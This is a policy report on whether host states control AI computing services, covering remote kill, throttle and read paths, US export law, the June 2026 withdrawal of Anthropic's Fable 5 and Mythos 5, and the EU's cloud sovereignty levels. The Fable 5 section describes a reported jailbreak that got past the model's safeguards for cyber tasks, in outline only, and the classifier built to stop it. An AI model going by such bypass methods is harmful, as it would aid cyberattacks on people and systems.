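# Host control of sovereign AI computing: design, law, safety and proliferation

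## Who controls an AI computing service: the basic distinctions

An AI computing service runs trained AI models in a data centre and lets people use them over a network. A ministry might send it a document to translate, or a bank might send it transactions to check for fraud, and the service returns the results. Most states buy such services from abroad. The United States and China control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind the most advanced AI and produce all fifty of the top-ranked foundation models (large general-purpose models that others adapt), according to Center for a New American Security figures cited in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026).

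"Sovereign AI" usually means government efforts to reduce this dependence, but definitions vary widely. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) defines it as the capability to govern important AI systems in line with national law while keeping enough autonomy over data, computing, models and safety controls. In *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, Frazier (2025) separates a strong form, in which every input is domestic, from a weak form, in which trusted allies control some inputs. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) survey what companies sell under the name in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* and call full self-sufficiency practically impossible.

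Host control is narrower than any of these. A host state, the state on whose territory the service physically runs, has host control when it alone can approve changes to the service's rules and no outside party has a remote path into the service. A remote path is any technical means by which someone outside the country can disable, throttle or read the service. The supplier is the company that provides the service's chips, software or models, or operates it. The supplier state is the state whose law binds that company, most often the United States.

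### Four questions

Four questions test whether a service meets that description:

- Who can disable it? A switch-off command counts, and so does anything with the same effect, such as cancelling a certificate that the machines need in order to start.
- Who can throttle it? To throttle a service is to reduce its speed, capacity or features without switching it off.
- Who can read it? Prompts, answers, stored files and records of who asked what all count.
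- Who approves rule changes? A rule change alters what the service permits. It can arrive as software, firmware, a new model version, a safety filter or a new access policy.

A service can protect customers from one form of host control but not the others. Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud, for example, lets customers keep their encryption keys outside Microsoft's cloud and revoke access at any time, which Meinhardt and colleagues say makes the data unreadable to Microsoft. But Microsoft still owns and runs the machines, so it can still disable or throttle the service.

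The question about rule changes probably matters most, because an update can add any of the other powers. For example, it can make software report usage when the previous version could not. A host state's right to approve updates is mostly a formality if the state has nobody who can inspect them.

Stark and Wilkie (2026), in *Sovereign 2.0*, reach a similar list from the engineering of cloud services. They ask who sets policy, who administers the systems, who controls the cryptographic keys, how data moves and leaves, who can inspect the logs, and who commands recovery in a crisis. Their standard is looser than host control in that it accepts foreign dependencies as long as no single provider, jurisdiction or support chain can determine the outcome under stress, whereas one working remote path defeats host control. It is stricter about recovery, which the four questions leave out even though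 a state can keep every outsider away from a service and still be unable to repair it.

### Five layers, and a way into each

A supplier's remote paths sit at different depths of the service, and closing one does nothing to the others.

The building, its electricity and its cooling form the bottom layer. The host state has the most control here, since the site is under its own law and its officials can physically enter it. But the makers of cooling and backup-power equipment often maintain it remotely, and someone who can adjust the chillers from abroad may be able to make the servers overheat and shut down. Stark and Wilkie count support channels among the places where foreign access remains despite local hosting.

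The next layer above the building is the chips and their firmware, the low-level software that starts a chip and governs how it runs. Firmware updates are the usual means of controlling this layer. Makers of advanced chips sign their firmware cryptographically so that the chips accept only firmware the maker has approved. The host therefore cannot write its own updates. It can refuse the maker's updates, but then it also goes without the security fixes they contain. Proposals for location checks and remote switches in AI chips would add more functions to this layer.

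A licence server is another path at the same layer, and an ordinary commercial product already uses one for throttling. NVIDIA, the dominant designer of AI chips, sells software that divides one graphics processor (GPU) among several virtual machines, which behave like separate computers. According to NVIDIA's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide*, a virtual machine starts at full capability and requests a licence over the network. If it has none after 20 minutes, programs that use CUDA, the company's system for general computation on its chips, slow down. After 24 hours without one, CUDA stops working. Under NVIDIA's newer documentation, *Licensing*, a machine that had a licence but lost contact with the server also enters a degraded state once a grace period ends.

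NVIDIA presumably built this to collect fees, and its reach is limited. The software check applies only to some configurations, and for the others NVIDIA relies on the licence agreement alone. Customers can also run the licence server on their own premises. A host that does this no longer needs a live connection to NVIDIA, but it still gets its licences from NVIDIA's online portal and depends on NVIDIA to renew them.

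The control plane is the software that schedules work, checks identities, manages keys and installs updates. S&P Global's *Compute sovereignty* counts it and key management among the things sovereignty depends on. An outside identity service is a common route to foreign control. If local administrators log in with accounts that a foreign system must verify, whoever runs that system can lock them out of on-site machines. Monitoring data is a less obvious route, because logs often go to a platform that the supplier manages abroad.

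The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run it. Suppliers of the most advanced models mostly keep their weights and sell access through a programming interface, which lets them replace or withdraw the model version a host uses. Singh and Sengupta (2025) add in *Sovereign AI* that a model can start out under national control and gradually slip out of it through continuous updates, retraining on user feedback and links to outside services. If the host stores its own copy of an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, the supplier can't replace or withdraw that copy.

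The top layer is the application people use, with its accounts, filters and interface. Suppliers normally log usage here. If the application passes part of its work to an analytics or AI service abroad, prompts may also leave the country without anyone having decided to export them.

It follows that an average is a poor measure of host control. Singh and Sengupta propose a sovereignty index that scores data, computing, models and norms from 0 to 1 and adds them up with policy weights:

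S = w_D·D + w_C·C + w_M·M + w_N·N, where the weights sum to 1.

Adding the scores suits the original purpose of deciding where a limited budget does the most good, because a high score for data can make up for a low one for models. But a supplier that can stop the control plane can stop the service, however well the host has secured everything else.

### Data in the country, local staff, and control

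Vendors use "sovereign" for three different things: data that stays in the country, operation by local staff, and control by the host state. The gap between local storage and state control is better known than the one between local operation and state control. Singh and Sengupta point out that a data localisation law can require a company to store data in the country without stopping foreign firms from accessing and managing it. Stark and Wilkie note that the Canadian government has long warned that foreign law may apply to cloud data wherever the servers are.

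Local staff are more easily mistaken for local control. For example, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, built its European Sovereign Cloud inside the European Union and separated it physically and logically from the rest of its network. Only staff resident in the EU operate it. Its data and operation are therefore local, and the separation probably closes many of the everyday remote paths described above. But AWS owns all of it through German subsidiaries, and Meinhardt and colleagues judge that it gives narrower protection from foreign law than clouds owned by a local partner.

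Nothing in that structure gives a European government the right to approve rule changes, so the service fails on that question. It is less clear who can disable the service. American law binds the parent company, which can instruct its subsidiaries. AWS and Microsoft have both promised to fight in court any order to suspend their European services, which Meinhardt and colleagues read as an implicit admission that such an order could reach them. Nobody can know beforehand whether staff in Germany would carry out a contested instruction.

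A different design puts a local company in charge. In France, S3NS runs on Google's technology and is majority-owned by the defence and electronics group Thales. Bleu, a joint venture of French telecom and IT firms, runs on Microsoft's technology. Ownership and administrative access move to France, but the French operators still depend on Google and Microsoft for each new version of the software, even where they decide when to install it. The European Commission treats such differences as matters of degree in its sovereignty levels for cloud services.

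The most thorough arrangement is a disconnected service, which has no live network link to its supplier. This should remove all remote paths, but Meinhardt and colleagues report doubts about how separate some of these systems are.

### Technical power and legal power

Technical power is the ability to reach into a running service. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) describes the host's side of it as operational control, the ability to observe the system, make decisions, validate them and act. Legal power is a state's ability to command the supplier, and it doesn't require a technical connection to the service.

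States claim jurisdiction on two main grounds. Under the territorial principle, a state has jurisdiction over what happens on its soil, which favours the host. Under the nationality principle, it has jurisdiction over its own people and companies even when they act abroad, which favours the supplier state. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, call a company that gives its home government such a claim a "jurisdictional hook". Several governments may have claims on the same building. According to the paper, whether a claim turns into control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements.

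A supplier state can use its legal power to cut off an AI service immediately if there is a remote path to it. In June 2026, customers of the major cloud platforms lost two Anthropic models because the legal duty fell on the models' supplier. If a host state owns its chips, holds the weights and keys, and has cut every link, the supplier state can only weaken the service gradually, by forbidding the supplier to sell spare parts, new chips or new models. Capacity then shrinks as failed chips go unreplaced, and the model falls behind those used elsewhere. Such restrictions can also delay a service before it starts, as when United States export controls on NVIDIA chips delayed Kazakhstan's procurement of its first supercomputer.

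A host state can soften the effect by stockpiling parts or buying from several suppliers. The second option is less effective than it sounds, because the most viable rivals of the big American suppliers are also American, and moving from NVIDIA's chips to AMD's or Intel's requires extensive rewriting of code. Damage can also cause the problem suddenly. After drone strikes affected AWS facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in 2026, operators had to settle who could reroute traffic, open capacity in another region or call in emergency help from suppliers. A company can also refuse to supply without any law requiring it to, as when OpenAI itself decided to shelve its Stargate UK data-centre project.

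### The review of 775 data centres

The review by Richardson and colleagues is the fullest attempt to measure how much of the world's computing outside the United States is exposed in this way. They looked for data-centre projects in 193 countries and found 775, existing and planned, in 123 of them, with about $360 billion of recorded investment. Collection ended in the third quarter of 2024. For each country, they put a standard question about "sovereign compute projects" to Perplexity, an AI search tool, and used ordinary searches and industry databases when it returned nothing clear. They then checked the underlying news articles, announcements and industry reports by hand.

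The review counts operators, meaning companies that run a data centre or provide cloud services from it. It does not measure how much American companies own. A firm that supplied only money or hardware does not count as an operator, but it appears in a wider tally of companies in any role. The review uses investment value as a proxy for computing capacity because few projects publish their number of chips.

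| Who operates the project | Share of all projects | Share of all value | Share of AI projects | Share of AI value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US companies | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese companies | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic companies | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign companies | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |
| *US companies in any role* | *27%* | *68%* | *41%* | *93%* |

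American firms thus operate fewer than a fifth of the projects, but these make up nearly half of the total value, so American firms tend to run the large ones. The review gives no overall share for chips. It reports that every AI project with available information about its GPUs used American designs, without giving the number of such projects.

Richardson and colleagues say that foreign companies operate about 53 per cent of the value, but this appears to include Chinese firms running data centres inside China. Without those, the figure is nearer 49 per cent. They also estimate that the United States could claim jurisdiction over about 76 per cent of the world's computing capacity, adding the 54 per cent on American soil to 48 per cent of the remaining 46. The 54 per cent comes from a Synergy Research Group release about hyperscale (very large) data centres, while the 48 per cent is a share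 of investment that includes unbuilt projects. They call the result rough. It may be too high because Chinese projects are poorly documented, or too low because some of the value with no identified operator may have an American one. Where the operator is known, American firms account for about 75 per cent of the value.

The sample is also incomplete, because a search for "sovereign" projects is more likely to find those described that way. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that Oxford researchers instead counted cloud regions (clusters of large, linked data centres) and found 225, of which 132 had AI chips, in only 33 countries.

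A more serious limit is that an operator's nationality indicates which government may have a legal claim on it, but very little about who has technical control. The dataset doesn't record who holds the keys, where the logs go or who approves updates. A domestic operator may rely on a foreign identity service, and an American operator may have given its customer the keys. The review doesn't directly address any of the four questions, but it does show that in many states that built data centres at home, a foreign government has a claim on the company that runs them.

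### The safety question and the proliferation question

A model running under host control might behave dangerously, or someone might use it to do serious harm, and the effects might cross the border. The remote paths that let a supplier cut off a ministry also let it withdraw a faulty model, tighten a filter or notice misuse in the logs. With those paths closed, only the host state can do these things. Safety then depends on whether the host state would notice a problem in time and be able and willing to stop the system, and on what other states could do if it did not. Remote paths also carry a risk, since an intruder or a hostile government might use them.

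The proliferation question is whether host control spreads dangerous AI capability, or the means to build it, to more states and groups. A host that holds chips and weights can repurpose them, copy the weights or lose them to theft, and no supplier can recall them. How much host control adds to proliferation depends on what capability is already available, and *Sovereign by necessity?* argues that attackers keep near-frontier capability whether or not states can buy frontier AI for their defence. It also depends on whether states that are refused control accept the refusal or start building their own AI.

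## The June 2026 withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the American company Anthropic switched off its two newest AI models for all customers worldwide. The US Commerce Department had ordered it that afternoon not to let foreign nationals use them without a licence, and Anthropic had no quick way to tell which of its users were foreign. The models stayed off for more than two weeks. The case shows how a supplier state can end a service abroad without technical access to it.

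### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few partners, who used it for defensive cybersecurity. A week earlier, the White House had issued an executive order on voluntary testing of advanced models before release. The order expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing (Rasser, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, 2026).

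Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then reported a jailbreak, a way to get round Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive took the findings to the Treasury Secretary. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. Under the letter, Anthropic needed a licence for any "export, re-export, or transfer" of either model to any destination or any foreign person, and faced civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic says the order took effect immediately, but according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), the company had 90 minutes to comply. It shut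 both models down that evening. Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

Two weeks of talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick exempted Mythos 5 from the controls for a list of "trusted partners" and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. The partners were American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The same day OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

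Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* says Mythos 5 was still limited to approved American institutions in July. Anthropic had to agree to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols for future releases, and report malicious activity, 9to5Mac reported. It also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic says that in over 99 per cent of cases the classifier stops the technique Amazon found, but that it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

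### What the government feared and what Anthropic disputed

Lutnick gave no reasons in his letter. The fullest account of the government's position comes from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, quoted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak that made a "cyber weapon" operable. Officials then asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Sacks said Anthropic refused. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) adds that officials reportedly also worried about unauthorised Chinese access.

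In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said it essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. According to the company, this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic also argued that nobody can yet make a model impossible to jailbreak, so recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases. It said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a statute and through a transparent process.

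Anthropic's later tests support its view of the danger. Its first statement mentioned only finding vulnerabilities, but in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same task to eight other models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight could do it.

If those results hold, the order took very little away from attackers. But they are Anthropic's own results, and Rasser wrote in late July that it was still unclear whether any third party had validated Amazon's claims. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which makes the department's order harder to understand. On 18 June, four House members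 asked Lutnick whether he had tested other companies' models to the same standard (*Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026, published by Rep. Liccardo's office).

### How export law reached a running model

Congress gave the Commerce Department its main powers over exports in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses them through the Export Administration Regulations, which cover intangible "technology" as well as physical goods. Under the regulations' "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States is treated as exporting it to that person's home country. An export order could therefore apply to Anthropic's own foreign engineers.

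BIS would normally publish a proposed rule and invite comments. With an "is informed" letter, it can skip both steps and tell one company that it now needs a licence. BIS had used such letters before to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown set out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second ground fits the order poorly, since the order applied equally to Canadians, the French and Russians.

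A more basic problem is whether someone who uses a model over a network has received an export at all. Rozenshtein separates three things that Commerce might be trying to control:

- The weights are the clearest case, because they are the technology itself. But ordinary users never receive them, so a control on weights would mostly affect Anthropic's foreign employees.
- The model's answers might count as technology if they contain information needed to build, for example, software for cyberattacks.
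- Access to the running model is the broadest target and the hardest to fit into the existing law.

Lutnick's order covered the third. But in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS had concluded that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown read the bill as evidence that legislators thought BIS did not already have that power.

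Commerce's best reply is probably that a user could acquire some of the technology without seeing the weights, through distillation. This means sending a model a huge number of questions and training a rival model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds with an analogy to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer executes, but the deemed-export rule still excludes that version. If the possibility of laborious extraction doesn't make sharing that version a release, it is hard to see why it should make access to a model one. The analogy is good, but it assumes that distillation is similarly laborious. Anthropic's own complaints that Chinese laboratories have copied its models' abilities this way give some reason to doubt that.

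Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was a near precedent. It would have controlled the weights of some models but did not address remote use, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Axios's *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) cites the research firm Gartner as saying that no government had previously blocked a model that customers were already using.

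No court had ruled on any of this before the controls ended. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may leave a court with little to decide. In November 2026 BIS went further on its own authority, issuing a rule that requires licences for some remote access to advanced chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the rule as a significant exception to BIS's earlier guidance on cloud computing. The rule covers computing power, not models, but it makes BIS less likely to treat the June order as a one-off.

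### Who could disable, throttle, read and change the service

Lutnick wrote a rule, and Anthropic carried it out through the control it already had over its own service. The government used no switch of its own. Companies like Anthropic usually run their frontier models on servers in the United States, as Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain* points out. The United States was therefore generally both the host state and the supplier state for customers abroad, whose own governments had no territorial claim on the service.

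Anthropic could disable the models, and Commerce could compel it to. Customers of the big cloud platforms waited longer to get Fable 5 back because Anthropic restored it on its own platforms first.

The shutdown covered all users because sorting them by nationality was difficult. A company's internal software can pass on requests from everyone who works there, so a foreign employee may use the models without ever logging in to Anthropic. A reliable nationality check would have let Americans keep the models, but foreign customers would still have lost them.

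Anthropic also throttled the service when it brought Fable 5 back. Until 7 July, subscribers on most plans could use only half of their weekly allowance on the model, and after that they needed separate usage credits. If the new classifier blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers it. The usage limit looks like an ordinary commercial decision, but the classifier was part of the settlement with the government.

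Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, a requirement it introduced with the model, before the dispute. It has since promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. Officials would still have to seek customers' prompts under separate laws on access to data.

Anthropic and the US government settled the rule changes between themselves. The company designed the new classifier in close cooperation with US officials, and CAISI tested it. Anthropic has also offered the US government expanded early access to future models and their safeguards. No other government had a right to approve or refuse the change, although it altered what the service would do for users in every country.

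### Two disputed cut-offs in 2025

Earlier arguments about this kind of power mostly concerned two cases in which Microsoft was the supplier and sanctions were the legal instrument. The facts of both cases are less clear than those of Anthropic's.

The first involved the International Criminal Court in The Hague. In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, which restricted what American companies could provide to him. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider. Many Europeans concluded that the US government could shut down an international court's computer systems. Microsoft says that it never ceased or suspended its services to the court, and that it was in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's disconnection. This wording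 doesn't make clear who closed the account.

The second case involved Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which the Russian company Rosneft holds a large stake. The European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara in July 2025, and within days Nayara lost access to its Microsoft email and other services. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, arguing that Microsoft had acted on its own reading of European law and that neither American nor Indian law required the cut-off. Microsoft restored the services before the end of July and said it was talking to the EU about keeping them running.

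Nayara's case is probably the more worrying of the two for a host state. The sanctions were European, not Indian or American, and Microsoft has large operations in Europe that it would not want to put at risk. A supplier that does business in many places can therefore face pressure from several governments, and may cut off a customer out of caution before anyone orders it to. However, a lawsuit in India seems to have helped.

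Microsoft has pledged to fight suspension orders in court, a promise that RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* traces to the company's European commitments of spring 2025. The pledge offers some protection against an order that is slow to take effect or legally doubtful, but much less against one that takes effect the same day, unless the supplier keeps the service running while it sues or a judge suspends the order immediately. Anthropic publicly disagreed with Lutnick's order but complied within hours.

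### How allied governments reacted

TechRound's *How Anthropic's Mythos 5 became a US-Canada-EU diplomatic crisis* reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed over-reliance on certain models and compared the situation to the links between banks that spread the 2008 financial crisis. It also quotes the European Commission's spokesperson as saying that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners". Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* reports that politicians and other prominent figures in Britain, France and the Netherlands spoke of a wake-up call and called access to frontier models critical infrastructure.

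At a lunch during the G7 summit, with President Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI present, President Macron of France warned that a country able to "turn off the switch" overnight would damage its own AI companies as well as the economies that depend on them. RUSI, a British defence think tank, reports that the leaders did not discuss the directive itself at the summit and that nothing conclusive came of the meeting.

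The allies also had a practical grievance. *Sovereign by necessity?* records that businesses and government users in their countries lost the models without warning or contractual remedy. Some of these users had been relying on the models for cyber defence, and CEPA, a transatlantic policy institute, argues that the order hurt defenders although it was meant to stop attackers.

The White House replied that it was balancing innovation with security concerns affecting the United States and its allies. That aim is reasonable, but the order did not distinguish allies from adversaries, and the exemptions of 26 June went first to American organisations. The order also undercut the administration's own programme for selling complete American AI systems to friendly countries. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, said the strategy behind the programme was "no longer relevant" to decision makers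 in Washington, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026). RUSI expects the episode to strengthen demands for domestic models, though these would be difficult to build.

### What host control would have changed

If an allied government had held a copy of Fable 5 on its own chips, with no link to Anthropic, that copy would have kept running on 12 June because Anthropic could not have stopped it. Lutnick's order also covered transfers within a foreign country, so passing the model from one ministry to another might have broken American law. But the US government could have enforced this only against people and companies within its reach, or by withholding later supplies.

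In practice the government would probably not have had a copy of Fable 5 yet. The model had been out for three days, and a state that inspects each version before approving it would almost certainly still have been using an older one. Anthropic's older models stayed available to everyone. Host control better protects access to a model that a country has relied on for a year than to one released that week.

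The weights would also have had to leave the United States. Washington can cut off remote access, though its authority to do so is doubtful. It has firmer ground for stopping a company from shipping weights, because export law fits them better than anything else about a model. A host state that sought the weights in place of remote access would therefore depend on a delivery that Commerce could probably refuse lawfully.

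Commerce could also have withheld later versions, including the improved classifier. The host's copy would then have kept the flaw that Amazon found until the host's own engineers fixed it. This would hardly have mattered if Anthropic is right about the jailbreak, but if Sacks is right, some of the host's users could have turned the model into a weapon, and Anthropic could not have withdrawn it.

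Owning the machines does not end American legal claims either. Under the November 2026 rule, chips already installed in a foreign data centre can need a new authorisation if the centre starts providing large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Such a claim does not switch the chips off, but an operator that ignores it may find it hard to buy more.

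An open-weight model avoids the problem of delivery, because the host can download it in advance, but it is weaker. In July 2026 CAISI judged the Chinese model GLM-5.2 comparable overall to an American model about six months older. A delay of that length is probably tolerable for translating documents but may not be for cyber defence. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes a British and American test of cyber skills in which the gap looked wider. On a simulated corporate network that took 32 steps to break into, the open-weight Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached 28.5. The testers had turned off the American models' safeguards, so the versions that customers can buy may have a smaller lead on such tasks.

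*Sovereign by necessity?* recommends that states also negotiate guarantees of access. In June, such a guarantee would have worked only if it bound the American government, because Anthropic would still have been subject to Lutnick's order even if it had promised access.

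## The European Union's sovereignty levels for cloud services

In October 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published the *Cloud Sovereignty Framework*, a method for grading how free a cloud provider is from foreign control. The Commission needed it to choose suppliers for the EU's own institutions. The framework predates the June 2026 withdrawal of Anthropic's models, but it addresses the same fear that access could be cut off from abroad.

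### How the Commission grades a provider

Evaluators judge each bid against eight objectives. The strategic objective concerns who owns, finances and directs the provider, and the legal objective concerns the provider's exposure to foreign law. The data and AI objective covers who holds the encryption keys, where processing happens and who develops the models. The operational objective concerns whether European staff could run and repair the service without the vendor. The supply chain objective covers the origin of the hardware, firmware and software, while the technology objective covers open standards, open source code and independence in processors. The last two objectives are security and environmental sustainability.

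The evaluators use the same answers to work out two results. The first is a Sovereignty Effectiveness Assurance Level, or SEAL. The buyer sets a minimum SEAL and rejects any bid that falls below it on any objective. The second is a Sovereignty Score, which helps rank the remaining bids.

| Level | Name | Control by non-EU parties | EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL-0 | No Sovereignty | Exclusive | Does not apply |
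| SEAL-1 | Jurisdictional Sovereignty | Exclusive | Applies formally, but is hard to enforce |
| SEAL-2 | Data Sovereignty | Indirect, with material dependencies | Applies and is enforceable |
| SEAL-3 | Digital Resilience | Marginal | Applies and is enforceable |
| SEAL-4 | Full Digital Sovereignty | None, and no critical dependencies | Is the only law that applies |

### Which level first keeps outsiders out

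These definitions don't mention switching a service off or reading its data, so a vendor's claim that a level guarantees anything about either needs checking. The European Commission published the detailed requirements in its *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance* in June 2026, after the first tender.

SEAL-3 is the lowest level that rules out a foreign party disabling the service. At SEAL-2, a provider that loses access to its underlying technology must be able to keep the service running, but updates and security patches may stop. The provider may also have "limited exposure" to export controls and similar measures. At SEAL-3, the Commission requires a complete guarantee of continuity, and no non-EU law may apply to the provider.

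The level needed to stop outsiders from reading a customer's data depends on how they would get access. SEAL-2 already requires that the customer fully control its data, including the encryption, which should keep out a supplier's engineers. But a foreign government may still have a legal claim on the provider at SEAL-2. The requirements exclude such claims only at SEAL-3.

The levels cover the other two questions from the start of this report, throttling and rule changes, less well. No requirement mentions throttling, although a guarantee of continuity might cover severe throttling. The guidance gives SEAL-3 customers access to the vendor's roadmap (its plan for future versions), and SEAL-4 puts the decision-making centres in the EU. Neither level gives a government the right to approve or refuse an update.

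The Commission also treats the whole EU as one host. A French company serving the Luxembourg government could in principle reach SEAL-4, even though the company must obey French law, which Luxembourg's parliament can't change. Treating the EU as one host is reasonable for the EU's own institutions, but a member state that wanted host control in the strict sense would have to count the other 26 as outsiders.

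### A worked example

Suppose a European company runs an AI service with its own European staff and European models, on American chips whose firmware it cannot inspect. Its Sovereignty Score is the weighted sum of the shares of available points it earns on each objective. The weights below are the Commission's, but the shares are invented.

| Objective | Weight | Share of points earned | Contribution |
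|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | 15% | 90% | 13.5 |
| Legal and jurisdictional | 10% | 90% | 9.0 |
| Data and AI | 10% | 80% | 8.0 |
| Operational | 15% | 100% | 15.0 |
| Supply chain | 20% | 25% | 5.0 |
| Technology | 15% | 60% | 9.0 |
| Security and compliance | 10% | 90% | 9.0 |
| Environmental sustainability | 5% | 60% | 3.0 |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **71.5** |

The chips lower the provider's scores for both supply chain and technology, and they rule out SEAL-4, which allows no dependence on non-EU suppliers. The provider can still reach SEAL-3, because the supply chain requirements at that level don't cover the origin of the chips. They require that most services be designed in the EU, that the provider deploy them locally and that no subcontractors work on critical services. The overall level is the lowest the provider reaches on any objective, so it will be SEAL-3 if the provider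 meets SEAL-3 on every objective.

Now suppose an American firm buys the company. The company's share of the points might fall from 90 to 30 per cent on the legal objective and from 90 to 50 per cent on the strategic one, which would take 12 points off its score. If the new owner also found European chips and tripled the supply chain share to 75 per cent, the score would recover to 69.5, almost where it started, even though an American court could now give orders to the owner. Under the SEAL rule, however, the company's level would fall to SEAL-2 at best.

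The Commission explains that it gives the law a weight of only 10 per cent because its procurement procedure already contains strong legal safeguards. A public body that copied this weighting without those safeguards would give foreign law too little importance.

### The first tender

The Commission put the method to use straight away, in a tender for cloud services for EU institutions, with SEAL-2 as the minimum. In April 2026 it awarded contracts worth up to €180 million over six years to four providers, according to The News International's *EU gains momentum in push for cloud sovereignty* (2026). The levels appear in the European Commission's *Commission advances cloud sovereignty through strategic procurement* (2026):

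- Post Telecom of Luxembourg, with the French firms OVHcloud and CleverCloud, reached SEAL-3.
- STACKIT, which belongs to the German retail company Schwarz Group, reached SEAL-3.
- Scaleway, part of the French telecoms group Iliad, reached SEAL-3.
- A group led by the Belgian telecoms company Proximus reached SEAL-2. It uses S3NS, the French operator that runs on Google's technology, along with Clarence and the French AI developer Mistral.

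A supplier state could gradually degrade a SEAL-3 service by refusing to sell replacement chips, so the Commission goes too far in describing these services as immune to supply chain disruption from outside the EU. In its own guidance, the Commission concedes that SEAL-4 is not a realistic level today because Europe depends on others for chips and hardware. This dependence is greatest for AI. The EU relies almost entirely on the United States and Asia for the most advanced chips, including AI chips, according to Mayer Brown's *The Proposed EU Technological Sovereignty Package And European Innovation Act* (2026).

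The grades also depend largely on bidders' own statements. Evaluators asked 43 questions, 19 of them separately for each technical layer, and checked the answers against supporting documents and public information. The Commission lists this reliance on self-declaration as a limitation of the method, mainly because it created work for evaluators. A more serious problem is that a provider may not know about a remote access path in equipment it bought.

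The News International reports that the Dutch government has since signed a framework agreement with STACKIT, and that Denmark's state railway, Swiss federal bodies and Germany's public broadcasters have since added sovereignty requirements to their own tenders.

### How American law reaches data in Europe

Much of the European argument about cloud services concerns the American CLOUD Act of 2018. The Act grew out of a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. American investigators had a warrant for them, and Microsoft argued that a warrant could not reach data abroad. Congress settled the question by passing the Act while the case was before the Supreme Court. Under the Act, a provider subject to American jurisdiction must hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is.

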